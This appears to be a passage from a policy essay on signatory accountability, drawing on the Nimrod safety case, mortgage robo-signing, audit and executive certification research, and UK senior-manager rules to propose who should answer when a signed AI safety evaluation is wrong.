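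The Nimrod had a safety case, the kind of structured argument that Google DeepMind now uses for its most capable models. Three organizations worked on it between 2001 and 2005. BAE Systems, the aircraft's manufacturer, wrote the first two phases. The Ministry of Defence's Nimrod team managed the project and completed the third. QinetiQ, a defense technology firm, was the independent adviser. The work took nearly four years and cost more than £400,000, according to the review's figures, quoted in Pennington's *Normalisation of Deviance*.

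BAE Systems left 40% of the hazards "Open" and 30% "Unclassified." The fire hazard from the hot air duct, number H73 on the list, was both. At handover meetings in 2004, BAE Systems gave the other two organizations the impression that it had finished the job, and according to Haddon-Cave it deliberately kept quiet about how many hazards it had left open. QinetiQ then signed off the work without reading any of BAE Systems' reports. The Ministry's team also signed, without reading them carefully. The team later assessed the remaining hazards itself and rated H73 "Tolerable."

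The three organizations behind the safety case failed at different points. BAE Systems' assurance was misleading from the start because its managers knew the work was incomplete. QinetiQ was supposed to check the work as an independent adviser, but its staff did not read the reports, so its signature provided no assurance. The Ministry's team could still have found the gaps by reading the reports, but it relied on a manufacturer that was hiding them and an adviser that had not looked for them. Someone relying on the safety case would reasonably have assumed that at least two of the three organizations had checked it.

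The finished document contained errors that a mechanic could have corrected. The Military Aviation Authority's *Manual of Air System Safety Cases*, guidance from the regulator that the Ministry set up after the review, goes through them:

- According to the safety case, a fire detection and suppression system protected the part of the aircraft where the fire later started. That part had neither.
- It described the hot air duct as in use only when the engines started. Crews routinely used it throughout the flight.
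- It put the chance of a leak from a fuel coupling at one in a million flying hours. By 2006, operational Nimrods had a leak about every two weeks.

One computer terminal, at a BAE Systems site, gave full access to the Nimrod's original safety case. Operators at the aircraft's home base, RAF Kinloss, did not know the safety case existed, so the people best placed to contradict it never had the chance to refuse to sign it.

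Haddon-Cave traced much of this to an assumption that the aircraft was "safe anyway" because it had flown for 30 years. That assumption probably explains the unread reports better than laziness does. It also makes the failure harder to prevent, because signatories who are already confident in the conclusion have little reason to read the evidence.

### How Haddon-Cave divided the blame

Haddon-Cave blamed both organizations and individuals, ten of whom he named. According to SKYbrary's *Nimrod Review*, he judged people by the standards reasonably expected of them at the time, given their rank and role, and named them only where he thought it fair and necessary.

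| Organization | What Haddon-Cave found | Its share of responsibility | People named |
|---|---|---|---|
| BAE Systems | Rushed the analysis and misled its customer about how complete it was | "Substantial" | 3 managers |
| Ministry of Defence's Nimrod team | Gave the project to a junior person without proper supervision, did not check the reports and signed anyway | "Substantial" | 3 members |
| QinetiQ | Never clarified its role, did not read the reports and signed anyway | "A share" | 2 managers |
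| Defence Logistics Organisation, the Ministry's support arm | Pursued cuts and reorganization that drew attention away from safety | "Particular responsibility," placed on two of its chiefs | 2 senior officers |

The Independent's *10 named and shamed over Nimrod crash* summarizes the findings on each person. George Baber, then a Group Captain and the leader of the Nimrod team, had failed to take reasonable care in signing off the project and had not followed procedures he had introduced himself. The head of air vehicle, who was supposed to manage the safety case, had handed it "wholesale" to a civilian safety manager who did not have enough experience. Haddon-Cave thought the safety manager should never have been put in that position, but criticized him for hiding his mistakes when he discovered them. At QinetiQ, the task manager had signed the reports, or approved their signing, without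 reading them. The technical assurance manager, whose job was to stop inappropriate sign-offs, had not stopped these.

Haddon-Cave concluded that the pressures on the organization went some way to explaining the failures of Baber and the head of air vehicle, "whilst not excusing" them. In the chapter of the review entitled *Cuts, Change, Dilution and Distraction (1998-2006)*, he described an organization told to cut its output costs by 20% in five years while it supported two wars. Baber told him that he had felt "abandoned" when the Ministry removed a layer of senior officers above him.

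Haddon-Cave seems about right to have blamed both the signatories and the organization. If he had blamed only the signatories, the Ministry could have replaced them and kept the budget targets that had distracted them. If he had blamed only the organization, the next team leader would have learned that nobody expects signatories to read what they sign. In a later speech, *Leadership & Culture, Principles & Professionalism, Simplicity & Safety* (2013), he said that the complexity of the Ministry's organization, rules and safety processes had made it hard to work out who was accountable for what.

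His claim that a properly prepared safety case would have prevented the crash is less certain, because somebody would still have had to pay for the repairs. In 1998 a team reviewing the fleet's airworthiness had warned that shrinking resources threatened safety, and people at the Ministry dismissed its concerns as "crew-room level, emotive comment." They might have dismissed a correct safety case too. One disaster also doesn't show how well safety cases work in general. Habli, Alexander and Hawkins observe that there is little empirical evidence about their benefits. No safety case for an aircraft that didn't crash has been investigated as thoroughly as this one.

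The findings had limited consequences for the individuals. BAE Systems' *Statement in response to Haddon-Cave Report into loss of Nimrod XV230* (2009) accepted full responsibility for failings in how the company had applied its own procedures, and apologized. But Owen reports in *Silence thwarts justice for Nimrod victims* that Baber never faced disciplinary action. He answered "no comment" to every question from RAF investigators, according to a book by the mother of one of the dead, and nearly everyone else they approached refused to cooperate. The investigators were trying to reconstruct years later what people had known when they signed. A short record of what each signatory had read, written at the time of signing, would have given them some evidence.

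### Robo-signing

When an American homeowner stops paying a mortgage, the company that collects the payments (the servicer) can foreclose, or take the home to recover the debt. In many states it must go to court to do this, where it usually proves the debt with an affidavit, a sworn written statement from an employee who claims personal knowledge of the facts. The affidavit lets the judge decide without hearing a witness, so the court relies on the employee having checked the facts.

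In the summer of 2010, lawyers defending homeowners questioned some of these employees under oath. The Congressional Research Service's *"Robo-Signing" and Other Alleged Documentation Problems* describes robo-signing as a small number of people signing a large number of affidavits and other legal documents, and names GMAC Mortgage, J.P. Morgan Chase and Wells Fargo among the servicers involved. One GMAC employee testified that he signed about 10,000 documents a month, which would have given him about a minute for each if he had done nothing else for eight hours every working day.

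US regulators then examined 14 mortgage servicers, which together handled more than two-thirds of the market. Their *Interagency Review of Foreclosure Policies and Practices* (Federal Reserve, OCC and OTS, 2011) covered about 2,800 borrowers' files and found that people who signed affidavits often had not personally checked the documents, or did not know enough about the facts they were swearing to. Some documents recorded an oath that nobody had administered. Most of the servicers also had improper practices for notaries, the officials who witness signatures.

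These affidavits were meaningless because the employees who signed them claimed knowledge they did not have. The notary was supposed to be a second check, but a notary who doesn't watch the signing or administer the oath adds only a stamp. Both checks failed because the servicer had far more foreclosures than its staff could process. About 2.4 million mortgages were in the foreclosure process at the end of 2010.

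Yet most of the facts in the affidavits seem to have been right. The borrowers were seriously behind on their payments, and the servicers held the documents that entitled them to foreclose. Where the fees charged did not match the servicers' records, the servicers had undercharged as often as overcharged. But examiners also found foreclosures that should have stopped, for instance because the borrower had just filed for bankruptcy, was protected as a member of the military, or was keeping up payments on a trial loan modification. An employee who signs everything will be right most of the time if most of the files are in order, but will miss exceptions like these, which a signer who read the file could have caught.

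A lawyer exposed the practice by asking a signer what he had done. The servicers' own controls had not exposed it. In July 2011 a Federal Reserve official told the House Financial Services Committee that internal audits and self-assessments had failed to identify specific weaknesses. Regulators found problems with quality control and internal audit at all 14 companies.

In February 2012 the five largest mortgage servicers agreed to a settlement worth about $25 billion with the federal government and 49 states. Most of it was relief for borrowers, such as reductions in what they owed, and about $1.5 billion was for cash payments to people who had lost their homes. The settlement also required future affidavits to be based on the signer's personal knowledge, as the law already did. It covered many other servicing abuses, so the $25 billion is not a measure of the harm that false signatures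 caused.

Nobody has a good measure of that harm. The regulators acknowledged they had looked at too few files to estimate how many foreclosures should not have gone ahead, and ordered each servicer to hire an independent firm to find out. In January 2013, with the work slow and expensive, they ended these reviews at ten servicers in exchange for $8.5 billion in payments and other relief. Borrowers got money sooner, but the public never learned how often the affidavits had been wrong.

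### Naming the audit partner

The Nimrod reports and the foreclosure affidavits were signed, so they can't show whether a named signature makes people more careful. Accounting researchers have been able to test this more directly because several countries have changed their rules on whether the partner in charge of an audit must be named.

From 2009, audit reports on UK companies carried the partner's signature as well as the firm's name. Carcello and Li (2013), in *Costs and Benefits of Requiring an Engagement Partner Signature*, compared UK companies' accounts before and after the change, and also with those of matched companies in the United States and elsewhere in Europe. Their main measure was abnormal accruals. Accruals are the part of profit that depends on accounting estimates rather than cash received, and they are abnormal when they differ from what a statistical model predicts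 for a company of that kind. Large abnormal accruals suggest that managers may be making the results look better than they are and that the auditor is allowing it.

*Impact of the disclosure of audit engagement partners on audit quality* reports that abnormal accruals, a common sign of manipulation, fell significantly after the rule. Companies also became less likely to just meet an earnings threshold, another common sign. The comparison with foreign companies generally supported these results. Audit fees also rose significantly. The partners may have done more work or charged more for the personal risk, but the fees alone don't show which.

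Liu (2017) found in *Does the Requirement of an Engagement Partner Signature Improve Financial Analysts' Information* that financial analysts had better information about UK companies after the change, partly because of better audits. This gives some support to Carcello and Li, but both studies cover the same rule in the same country, so anything else that improved British accounts in those years could have produced both results.

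The Netherlands began requiring individual audit partners to sign audit reports before the UK did. *Audit quality effects of an individual audit engagement partner signature mandate* (Blay, Notbohm and colleagues, 2014) compared Dutch audits before and after the change, using the UK as a control, and found no substantial change on several measures of quality.

American regulators chose a weaker rule. Since early 2017, audit firms have had to name the partner in a public filing called Form AP, but the partner does not have to sign the audit report personally. Burke, Hoitash and Hoitash (2019), in *Audit Partner Identification and Characteristics*, used the first of these filings to study the partners and found some improvement in audit quality after the rule took effect. Cunningham, Li and colleagues (2019), in *What's in a Name?*, studied the same early period using several comparison groups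 and found little evidence that the rule itself had changed audit quality or fees.

The two American papers illustrate what a before-and-after comparison can't show. Suppose, with invented numbers, that 20% of companies have suspicious accounts before a rule and 15% have them afterwards. The rule appears to have prevented a quarter of the problem. But if the share also fell from 20% to 16% among similar companies that the rule did not affect, the rule can account for only one of the five percentage points. This second calculation, called difference-in-differences, assumes that without the rule the share would have changed by the same amount in both groups. The British signatures began during a financial crisis, when auditors, managers and regulators everywhere had other reasons to change their behavior, and the crisis did not hit every country in the same way.

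Good comparison groups are also hard to find, because when a rule covers every listed company, no similar company is exempt. Researchers have to use foreign companies, or companies that the rule should affect less.

The rules also differed, and signing a report may affect a partner more than being named in a database. In the United States, inspectors, the audit firm and the company's audit committee already knew who the partner was and could punish poor work, so publishing the name may have added little. Some of the disagreement may be noise, since abnormal accruals measure audit quality only indirectly and studies could easily miss a modest improvement. The fairest reading is that a personal signature may help somewhat where accountability was vague, and that publishing a name has no effect researchers can reliably detect where accountability was already strong.

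### When chief executives certified the accounts

The evidence on executive certificates is harder to interpret because Sarbanes-Oxley introduced them in 2002 along with a new audit regulator, audits of internal controls and longer prison sentences. Arthur Andersen, one of the largest audit firms, had also just collapsed. Lobo and Zhou (2006), in *Did Conservatism in Financial Reporting Increase after the Sarbanes-Oxley Act?*, found that companies reported more cautiously after the Act. The certificate may have contributed, but a before-and-after comparison can't separate its effect from those of the other changes.

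The Securities and Exchange Commission created one cleaner test in June 2002, a month before Congress passed the act. It ordered the chief executives and finance chiefs of several hundred large companies to swear to their recent accounts, mostly by August 14, so researchers could see how investors reacted when a particular company's executives signed. Bhattacharya, Groznik and Haslem (2007), in *Is CEO Certification of Earnings Numbers Value-Relevant?*, found that investors hardly reacted. Hirtle (2006), in *Stock Market Reaction to Financial Statement Certification by Bank Holding Company CEOs*, studied the 42 banking groups under the order and found that their shares rose by an extra 0.3% to 0.6% on average around certification.

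These results can both be true. A bank's assets are hard for outsiders to value, so investors may learn something from an executive's oath that they couldn't work out themselves. If so, signatures should matter more for AI evaluations than for a supermarket chain's accounts, since outsiders can see even less of an evaluation than of a bank's assets. However, both papers measured what investors believed on the day. Neither shows that executives who had to swear produced more accurate accounts, and an oath can reassure a bank's investors even if it later turns out to be worthless.

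Cohen, Dey and Lys (2008), in *Real and Accrual-Based Earnings Management in the Pre- and Post-Sarbanes-Oxley Periods*, found that after 2002, US companies did less to make their profits look better through accounting estimates but more through real business decisions, such as cutting research spending or offering discounts to bring sales forward. The resulting accounts can be entirely accurate, so an executive can certify them honestly.

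The AI equivalent would be a developer whose signed scores become more reliable even as it shifts toward tests that suit it. A signatory who vouches only for the score on the RNA task has no reason to object when the company drops a harder task, which is another reason to list the omitted tests on the signed page.

### Signing first, and senior managers at banks

The idea of having people sign forms at the top attracted a good deal of attention in the 2010s. Shu, Mazar and colleagues (2012) reported that people were more honest when they signed before filling in a form than when they signed at the bottom afterward. Their evidence included a field experiment with a car insurer, in which customers who signed first appeared to admit to driving about 10% more miles.

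The original team and two new colleagues later tested the finding in six further experiments with thousands of participants and found no effect (Kristal, Whillans and colleagues, 2020). In 2021 the three researchers who run the blog Data Colada, working with an anonymous team, showed that somebody had fabricated the insurance data, and the journal withdrew the 2012 paper. Anyone designing a certificate for AI evaluations can therefore put the signature wherever it fits, and has reason to be suspicious of claims that small changes to a form will make signatories honest.

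Since 2016, the UK's Senior Managers Regime has required banks to make named executives responsible for particular parts of the business, with legal duties attached. When the Prudential Regulation Authority, which supervises banks, evaluated the regime in 2020, about 95% of the firms it surveyed thought it had a positive effect on how individuals behaved. In 2019, after interviewing banks, the Financial Conduct Authority reported that senior managers generally understood what they were accountable for, but that some firms had trouble explaining what a breach of the conduct rules would look like in their own business.

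The 95% approval rate may be inflated, because the respondents were telling their own regulator what they thought of its rules. Executives may well have become more careful, but they may also have become better at documenting care, and a survey can't distinguish the two. The evaluation had no comparison group of similar banks outside the regime, and it did not establish that making named people responsible led to fewer failures. It is reasonable evidence that executives noticed the regime and took it seriously, whereas the Nimrod signatories did not take their reports seriously.

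### What carries over to AI evaluations

The failures apply to AI safety evaluations better than the measured effects do. A safety case that credits an aircraft with a fire suppression system it doesn't have is uncomfortably similar to a certificate for Anthropic's bioweapons filters during the months when they were not running on its feedback platforms. In both cases, nobody asked the few people close to the equipment who could have corrected the claim.

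People can make the "safe anyway" assumption about AI too. Developers release a new model every few months, and each release without a disaster makes the next evaluation feel more like a formality. METR's confidence in Claude Opus 4.6 rested partly on weeks of public use without a major incident, but the Nimrod fleet had 30 years of such evidence. That evidence also came from different conditions, because the Ministry had started using the aircraft more heavily and refueling it in the air more often. A new AI model with new tools differs from its predecessor by much more than that.

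Volume is likely to become a problem as well. The Mythos 5.1 system card is more than 200 pages long, so reading it at two minutes a page takes nearly seven hours, not counting the transcripts. If a law required one executive to sign for every evaluation in it, that executive would soon be in the GMAC employee's position. Fewer signatures, each with time set aside for reading, would be worth more.

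The research on partners and executives is much harder to apply to AI evaluations, because all of it concerns a field in which mistakes tend to come out. When companies restate their accounts or go bankrupt, somebody looks at who signed. If a developer wrongly certifies that a model can't help make a biological weapon, there may be no later event to expose the error, and the certificate will then look as good as a correct one. Perhaps nobody with the means to build a weapon tries, the safeguards stop those who do, or the developer replaces the model after ten weeks.

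This weakens the incentive that a signature is supposed to create. A careless signatory's expected loss is roughly the chance that the result is wrong, times the chance that someone discovers the error and traces it back to the signatory, times what the signatory would then lose. Suppose there is a 10% chance of error and exposure would cost the signatory $1 million in earnings. If half of all errors come to light, signing without reading has an expected cost of $50,000. If only 2% do, the expected cost is $2,000, and an executive with a launch date may decide that reading isn't worth the time.

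Inspectors can raise that figure without waiting for a catastrophe. If outsiders rerun a random one in five signed evaluations and catch half the errors in them, they will find about 10% of all errors. The expected cost then rises from $2,000 to nearly $12,000. This is still far below $50,000, so the penalty or the share of evaluations checked would have to be larger.

Inspectors can also check what the signatory did, even if they don't know the truth about the model. In 2005, more than a year before the fire, anyone could have asked QinetiQ's managers whether they had read the reports. The lawyers who exposed robo-signing asked the signer how he had spent his time, and didn't need to prove that any borrower had been up to date with payments. An AI regulator could ask a sample of signatories which transcripts they opened and what they queried, then compare their answers with the access logs.

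AI developers could test the effect of signatures on evaluation accuracy better than accountants ever have. A developer could choose at random which evaluations need a named signatory, and have a separate team re-perform all of them without knowing which had one. Random choice would remove the need to compare different years or countries. To have an 80% chance of detecting a fall in the error rate from 5% to 2.5%, the developer would need about 900 evaluations in each group, so several companies would probably have to pool their results. The trial would miss any fault that re-performance repeats, such as a biology test that measures the wrong skill.

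## Who should answer when a signed result is wrong

Suppose an inspector reruns a signed evaluation and finds that the model can do something the signatory said it could not. Someone should explain the mistake, and someone may have to pay for the damage or deserve punishment, but these need not be the same person. A company can pay compensation that would ruin an individual, but a court can't send a company to prison. The person best able to explain the mistake may be a junior engineer who did nothing wrong.

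People tend to take one of four positions on who should answer when a signed result is wrong. The signatory could answer for everything, or only for failing to make reasonable inquiries. Each person involved could answer for their own part. Or the company could answer, with individuals punished only for dishonesty.

### Many hands and crumple zones

The political theorist Dennis Thompson called the underlying difficulty the "problem of many hands" in a 1980 article on government officials, *Moral Responsibility of Public Officials*. When many people contribute to a decision in different ways, it is hard even in principle to identify who is responsible for it. Thompson (2017), in *Designing Responsibility*, extends the argument to oil spills, bank failures and other disasters that large organizations cause. He holds people responsible for an outcome if they helped to cause it, unless they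 acted in ignorance or under compulsion. He then rejects many of the excuses that people in organizations give:

- "I didn't know" fails if the person avoided finding out or was negligent. An executive need not have foreseen the exact mistake. It is enough that mistakes of that kind were likely, for instance because staff were under pressure to finish quickly.
- "I had no choice" usually means that all the choices were unpleasant. The person still answers for the one they made.
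- "Someone else would have done it" would excuse each person in turn, until nobody was responsible.

Thompson also recommends describing the failure precisely. It may be easy to name the person who left three runs out of a report even when it is impossible to name the person who caused an unsafe release.

The philosophers Braham and van Hees distinguish two situations that "many hands" can describe. In a responsibility void, several people's actions combine to produce an outcome for which none of them is responsible. In fragmentation, people are responsible, but for different features of the outcome. A wrong evaluation result could come from either. If responsibility is fragmented, an investigator can determine who is responsible for which feature, but in a void nobody is to blame, so the remaining decision is who should bear the loss.

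Blame can also fall on the wrong person. *Moral Crumple Zones* (Elish, 2019) describes how a person with little control over an automated system can take the blame when it fails. This protects the technology's reputation, much as a car's crumple zone protects the driver. One of Elish's examples is the 1979 partial meltdown at the Three Mile Island nuclear plant. Operators shut off pumps that were cooling the reactor, and a *Los Angeles Times* headline soon blamed the accident mainly on human error. But a valve had jammed open, and the control room had no direct indicator of the cooling water level in the steam generators. Managers had also known for weeks about trouble with the pipe that set off the accident. Elish doesn't deny that the operators made mistakes, but she objects that the people who designed the control room and ran the plant received much less attention.

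When a program runs and grades an evaluation, few people are involved, and one of them is the person who signs the result.

### The signatory answers for everything

Holding signatories responsible for a wrong result, whatever they knew, is easy to enforce. A regulator has to prove only that the result was wrong and that a particular person signed it, so the signatory gains nothing by staying ignorant. Signatories also choose the job, and companies usually pay them well for it.

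American food and drug law comes close to this position through the responsible corporate officer doctrine. The leading case is *United States v. Park* (U.S. Supreme Court, 1975). John Park was president of Acme Markets, a food chain with about 36,000 employees. In April 1970 the FDA wrote to him about rodents in the company's Philadelphia warehouse. In late 1971 its inspectors found rodents in the Baltimore warehouse, and in March 1972 they found contaminated food there again. Park had left sanitation to "dependable subordinates," and testified that he didn't believe he could have done anything more constructive. A jury convicted him on five counts, and the trial court fined him $50 for each.

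An appeals court overturned the conviction, but the Supreme Court restored it by six votes to three. The Court ruled that prosecutors must show that an executive had the authority to prevent or correct the violation and failed to do so, but not that the executive took part in it or knew about it. Because the law doesn't require what is "objectively impossible," an executive can argue that they had no power to prevent the violation. That defense would have been difficult for Park. The Court observed that even if nobody could control daily conditions in 874 stores, it did not follow that he couldn't deal with basic sanitation in 16 warehouses.

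The 1970 letter counted against Park because largely the same people handled sanitation in both cities, so he had reason to know that his system of delegation was not working. An Anthropic executive who signed a future biology result without asking which snapshot the testers had used would have a similar problem, since the Mythos 5.1 card has already shown that the company can get this wrong.

The three dissenting justices accepted that carelessness could justify a conviction. They objected that the trial judge had told jurors to convict Park if he was "responsible" without explaining what the word meant. An AI rule that makes an executive "responsible for evaluations" would have the same fault unless it listed what the executive must do.

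Making the signatory answer for everything also has a drawback that is easy to miss in the Park case, where the fines came to $250. Heavy penalties will sometimes fall on people who checked carefully and were unlucky, but light ones let executives "take responsibility" without suffering any consequences, as Thompson complains.

### The signatory answers for failing to inquire

The case for punishing signatories only when they fail to make reasonable inquiries is that they can control how hard they look for mistakes, but can't fully control whether other people make mistakes or lie. This rule can also give them a stronger reason to be careful.

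In the earlier example, an invented signatory with $1 million to lose faced an expected cost of $50,000 for signing without checking, given a 10% chance of error and a 50% chance that any error would come to light. If proper checking halved the chance of error to 5%, it would save a signatory who answers for every error $25,000. It would save $50,000 if the signatory answered only for careless work, because a careful signatory would lose nothing. Even if regulators wrongly blamed one in five careful signatories whose errors came to light, checking would still save $45,000.

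The calculation assumes that a regulator can tell afterwards whether the signatory was careful. This is plausible if the signatory kept records, but having to check makes a reasonable-inquiries rule cost more to enforce.

The UK's Senior Managers Regime for banks is the best-developed version. Under an earlier plan, the law would have presumed senior managers responsible for rule-breaking in their areas. JD Supra, a legal news site, notes that critics called this a "presumption of guilt," and that a "duty of responsibility" replaced it on May 10, 2016. The regulator now has to prove its case. Guidance in the FCA's *DEPP 6.2 Deciding whether to take action* (the FCA is the Financial Conduct Authority) sets out what it must show:

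- The firm broke a rule.
- The senior manager was responsible for managing the activity in question.
- The manager did not take the steps that a person in their position could reasonably be expected to take.

The FCA compares the manager with a competent person in the same job, with the same responsibilities, at the same time. Its guidance lists 18 considerations, several of which suit AI evaluations well. These include whether the manager delegated to somebody with the skill and seniority for the task and then oversaw them, whether the manager challenged and corroborated what staff reported, and whether the manager got an independent expert opinion where appropriate. The FCA does not discipline managers merely because something went wrong in their area.

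A British banking case shows how this works when an executive relies on a supplier's word. In April 2018 TSB, which had about 5.2 million customers, moved its systems to a new computer platform. Its chief information officer, Carlos Abarca, had attested that the supplier, SABIS, was ready. According to the Prudential Regulation Authority's *Final Notice* (2023), he relied on a letter that SABIS had sent about two weeks earlier, while some tests were still unfinished. The letter cited confirmations from subcontractors, but these contained caveats and were partly based on what the subcontractors hoped or expected. Abarca did not check whether SABIS had examined them critically. He described the letter in one paragraph of his attestation but did not attach a copy, and the board never saw the letter.

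The data moved successfully, but online banking, telephone banking and payments had serious problems, and all 550 branches were affected. The regulator fined the bank £18.9 million. It later fined Abarca £81,620, after a 30% discount for settling, because he had not taken reasonable steps to supervise the supplier. It did not find that he had lied. The law firm Linklaters describes the action against Abarca as the first British enforcement under the conduct rules for senior managers, and advises executives to attach the confirmations they rely on so that the board can read them.

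SABIS belonged to the same group as TSB, and Abarca had run its Spanish company before he joined the bank. He may have trusted the supplier more because he knew it. An AI executive who has worked with the same testing contractor for years could easily make the same mistake.

The UK is now simplifying this regime. The UK government's *Reforming the Senior Managers & Certification Regime* (2026) sets out plans to halve the regulatory burden while keeping individual accountability. Firms would not always need a regulator's approval before appointing a senior manager. The statute would no longer require an annual certificate for less senior staff who could do significant harm, or a written statement of each senior manager's responsibilities. Regulators would decide what should replace these requirements. These changes need an act of Parliament. Regulators could make other changes themselves,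 and most of the FCA's first set took effect on April 24, according to its *Senior Managers and Certification Regime review* (2026).

AI regulators could learn from both halves of this reform. Some respondents told the UK government that the annual certificate had become a formality, even though large firms were making thousands of individual assessments a year to produce it. A developer that collected sub-certifications from everyone who worked on an evaluation would probably also do a lot of work for a formality. The statement of responsibilities is more useful, at least for signatories, because the FCA consults it when deciding whether a manager was in charge of the activity that went wrong. Firms complained mainly about having to update it for trivial changes.

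### Each person answers for their own part

A toxicologist who signs a report on tissue samples answers for the tissue samples. On this view, an AI contractor, a grader and the manager who writes the summary should likewise each answer for their own work. This is the fairest of the four positions because people answer for what they knew and controlled. It also covers people whom a rule about signatories would miss.

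Thompson has defended a version of this view since 1980, when he argued that personal responsibility was a better approach than blaming either whoever is at the top or everyone together. But he also recognizes that in a large disaster, the harm can be far greater than the individual faults combined. If five people each make a small, forgivable mistake and together let a dangerous model through, five small penalties will not seem adequate.

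Thompson's remedy is to make somebody responsible for the organization's design. After a failure, investigators separate individual mistakes from structural defects. The organization then appoints named overseers to watch for such defects and fix them or recommend changes. If the overseers neglect that duty, people will know whom to blame for the next failure, even if many others contributed to it. Thompson admits that this solves the problem of many hands by adding more people, though with more precisely defined jobs.

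The overseer has to be both independent and well informed, and these requirements conflict because people learn about an organization's bad habits partly from friends inside it, whom they find hard to criticize. At an AI developer, a former member of the evaluation team would know where to look for problems but might be too loyal to report them. An outsider would have the opposite difficulty. Appointing one of each would help, provided both saw the same records.

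### The company answers, and individuals only for dishonesty

The company chose the tests, set the deadlines and earns the revenue from the release. It also has the money to compensate victims and the authority to change its procedures. Philosophers who favor collective responsibility add that blaming the organization avoids blaming individuals unfairly. People may also speak more freely to investigators if they don't expect punishment.

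This position needs an exception for individuals who lie, and section 906 of the Sarbanes-Oxley Act is a good model. It requires a company's chief executive and chief financial officer to certify that a financial report complies with the law and fairly presents the company's condition. Under Title 18 of the U.S. Code, an officer who certifies a report knowing that it does not meet these requirements faces a fine of up to $1 million and up to 10 years in prison. If the officer does so "willfully," the limits are $5 million and 20 years.

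Those severe penalties apply only to officers who knew the report was false. American courts generally treat deliberately avoiding a fact as knowing it, but an officer who carelessly signs a false report does not commit this crime. A 2003 law review comment, *Executive Certification Requirements in the Sarbanes-Oxley Act of 2002*, argued that Congress should make reckless certification a crime too.

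Knowledge is also hard to prove. Richard Scrushy, the former head of the health care company HealthSouth, was the first chief executive charged under the Act. Prosecutors accused him and his associates of recording as much as $2.7 billion in fake revenue. Two other former executives had pleaded guilty to crimes that included false certification. Scrushy's lawyer argued that the law criminalized something executives do all the time, signing long reports that other people have written. In 2005 a jury acquitted Scrushy of all 36 charges. The jury may well have been right, but the case shows how little a regulator can expect from section 906 when the signatory denies knowing.

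The larger weakness is that a fine on a company falls on its shareholders, and perhaps its staff, most of whom had nothing to do with the evaluation, and nobody inside learns which decision was wrong. Thompson similarly criticizes the official commission on the September 11 attacks for declining to blame individuals. One of its co-chairs later said that naming people would have destroyed the commission, and that newspapers would have reported little else. That was a sensible political judgment, but Thompson thinks it left future officials with less guidance about what their predecessors had done wrong.

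### One wrong result with three possible causes

Imagine a developer that hires a contractor to test whether its new model can plan a dangerous laboratory procedure. The contractor reports 400 attempts and no successes. The head of evaluations signs a statement that the model cannot do the task, and the chief executive releases the model. Three months later, a university group gets the model to do it. Investigators might discover any of the following:

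- Hidden runs. The contractor made 420 attempts. The model succeeded in 20 of them, and the contractor deleted those and certified that it had left nothing out.
- A missing warning. A junior analyst had told her team leader that the grader was marking some correct plans as failures. The team leader thought she was probably wrong and left the warning out of a two-page summary, which was all the signatory read.
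- A weak method. Everyone followed the prompting method that the whole industry used. Researchers later found a better one, and with it the model succeeds.

The four positions assign the blame as follows.

| Who should answer | Hidden runs | Missing warning | Weak method |
|---|---|---|---|
| The signatory, for everything | The signatory | The signatory | The signatory |
| The signatory, for failing to inquire | The signatory, if a reasonable check would have found the missing runs | The signatory, for relying on a summary without asking about objections | Nobody |
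| Each person, for their own part | The contractor | The team leader | Nobody, unless someone had reason to doubt the method |
| The company, and individuals for dishonesty | The company and the contractor | The company | The company |

The contractor deserves most of the blame for the hidden runs because it lied. Whether the signatory shares it depends on what she could have checked. If the model ran on the developer's computers, the developer's logs recorded 420 attempts, and comparing that number with the 400 transcripts would have taken minutes. A signatory who skipped this check did much what Abarca did at TSB, and should answer for it. The deception was foreseeable, because a contractor that hopes for more work has an obvious reason to deliver good news. But if the contractor ran the model on its own machines and falsified those logs too, a signatory who asked for the logs and tested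 a sample did what anyone could reasonably expect. Punishing her would teach other signatories that checking is pointless.

The company should still compensate anyone harmed, even if the signatory was careful. It chose the contractor, and it can sue the contractor to get its money back.

The missing warning is the hardest of the three to judge, because nobody lied. The team leader answers for leaving it out. He was free to think the analyst was wrong, but he should not have decided alone to omit the warning, since the signature depended on it. The signatory answers for the way information reached her, as an officer does under the fourth clause of the Sarbanes-Oxley certificate. She could have asked what the summary omitted and whether anyone had objected. If the team leader had then told her that nobody had, nearly all the blame would move to him. A chief executive who had insisted on two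 pages by Friday would also bear some of the blame.

The analyst should not answer for anything, but she could easily be blamed. Investigators might criticize her for sending only one email or for not using the official reporting channel. That would be unfair because she was the only person who noticed the problem and reported it.

Holding only the company responsible for a wrong signed result works badly. The company would pay a fine, and the next team leader would learn that they can safely omit a warning as long as nobody can prove bad intent.

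The case of the weak method leaves a responsibility void, because nobody deceived anyone and nobody could reasonably have known about a technique that did not yet exist. The signatory passes the FCA's test, which asks what a competent person would have done "at that time." The FCA also promises not to act against conduct that followed its published guidance at the time. The company should still pay for any damage, because it profited from the release and can absorb or insure against the loss more easily than the victims can.

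But following common practice shouldn't always be a defense. In 1932 an American appeals court held the owners of two tugboats liable for barges lost in a storm because the tugs lacked working radios, even though most of the industry didn't supply them either. Radios were cheap and obviously useful. Similarly, if several researchers had already warned that the standard prompting method missed abilities, and a better one took little extra time or money, using the standard method would be negligent. Evaluation methods change so quickly that using an accepted one can become careless within months.

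The signatory may also have claimed more than the evidence supported. If the evidence showed only that the model had failed 400 times under a particular method, but she signed a statement that it could not do the task, she should answer for the overstatement.

Her duties also continue after she signs. Once the university group publishes its finding, she knows that her statement is wrong. If she leaves it standing while customers rely on it, that is a new failure, regardless of how good the original test was. Somebody should have the job of watching for new methods that undermine old results, and one of Thompson's overseers would be a good choice.

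A combination of positions gives a satisfactory answer to all three variants, which none of the four does alone. Under it, the company compensates people for a wrong result whatever the cause. The signatory answers for inquiring carelessly and for claiming too much. Everyone else answers for the part they controlled, and anyone who lies faces a heavier penalty. This is less tidy than making one person answer for everything, and investigators have to work out what happened, but it gives each person a reason to do their own job properly.

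### Scapegoats and the right to refuse

A developer could hire a well-paid evaluation officer, give them little authority, and dismiss them after the first serious mistake. The regulator would then have someone to blame while the company kept using the same methods. Elish mentions the term "liability sponge" for people in this position.

The best protection is to match liability to power. Under the Park doctrine, an executive who could not have prevented a violation has a defense. For AI evaluations, a rule could go further and require the developer to give the signatory certain powers before the signature counts:

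- The right to refuse to sign, in whole or in part.
- The right to delay a release for a fixed period, perhaps two weeks, to finish a check.
- Access to the raw records and to the people who made them.
- Enough staff and computing power to rerun part of the test.

A refusal to sign also needs consequences. The chief executive might still be allowed to release the model, but would have to sign personally, and the page would state that the evaluation officer had refused and why. Without that disclosure, the company could look for someone more willing to sign. Financial regulators faced this problem with auditors, and American listed companies must now publicly report when an auditor resigns and any recent disagreements over the accounts.

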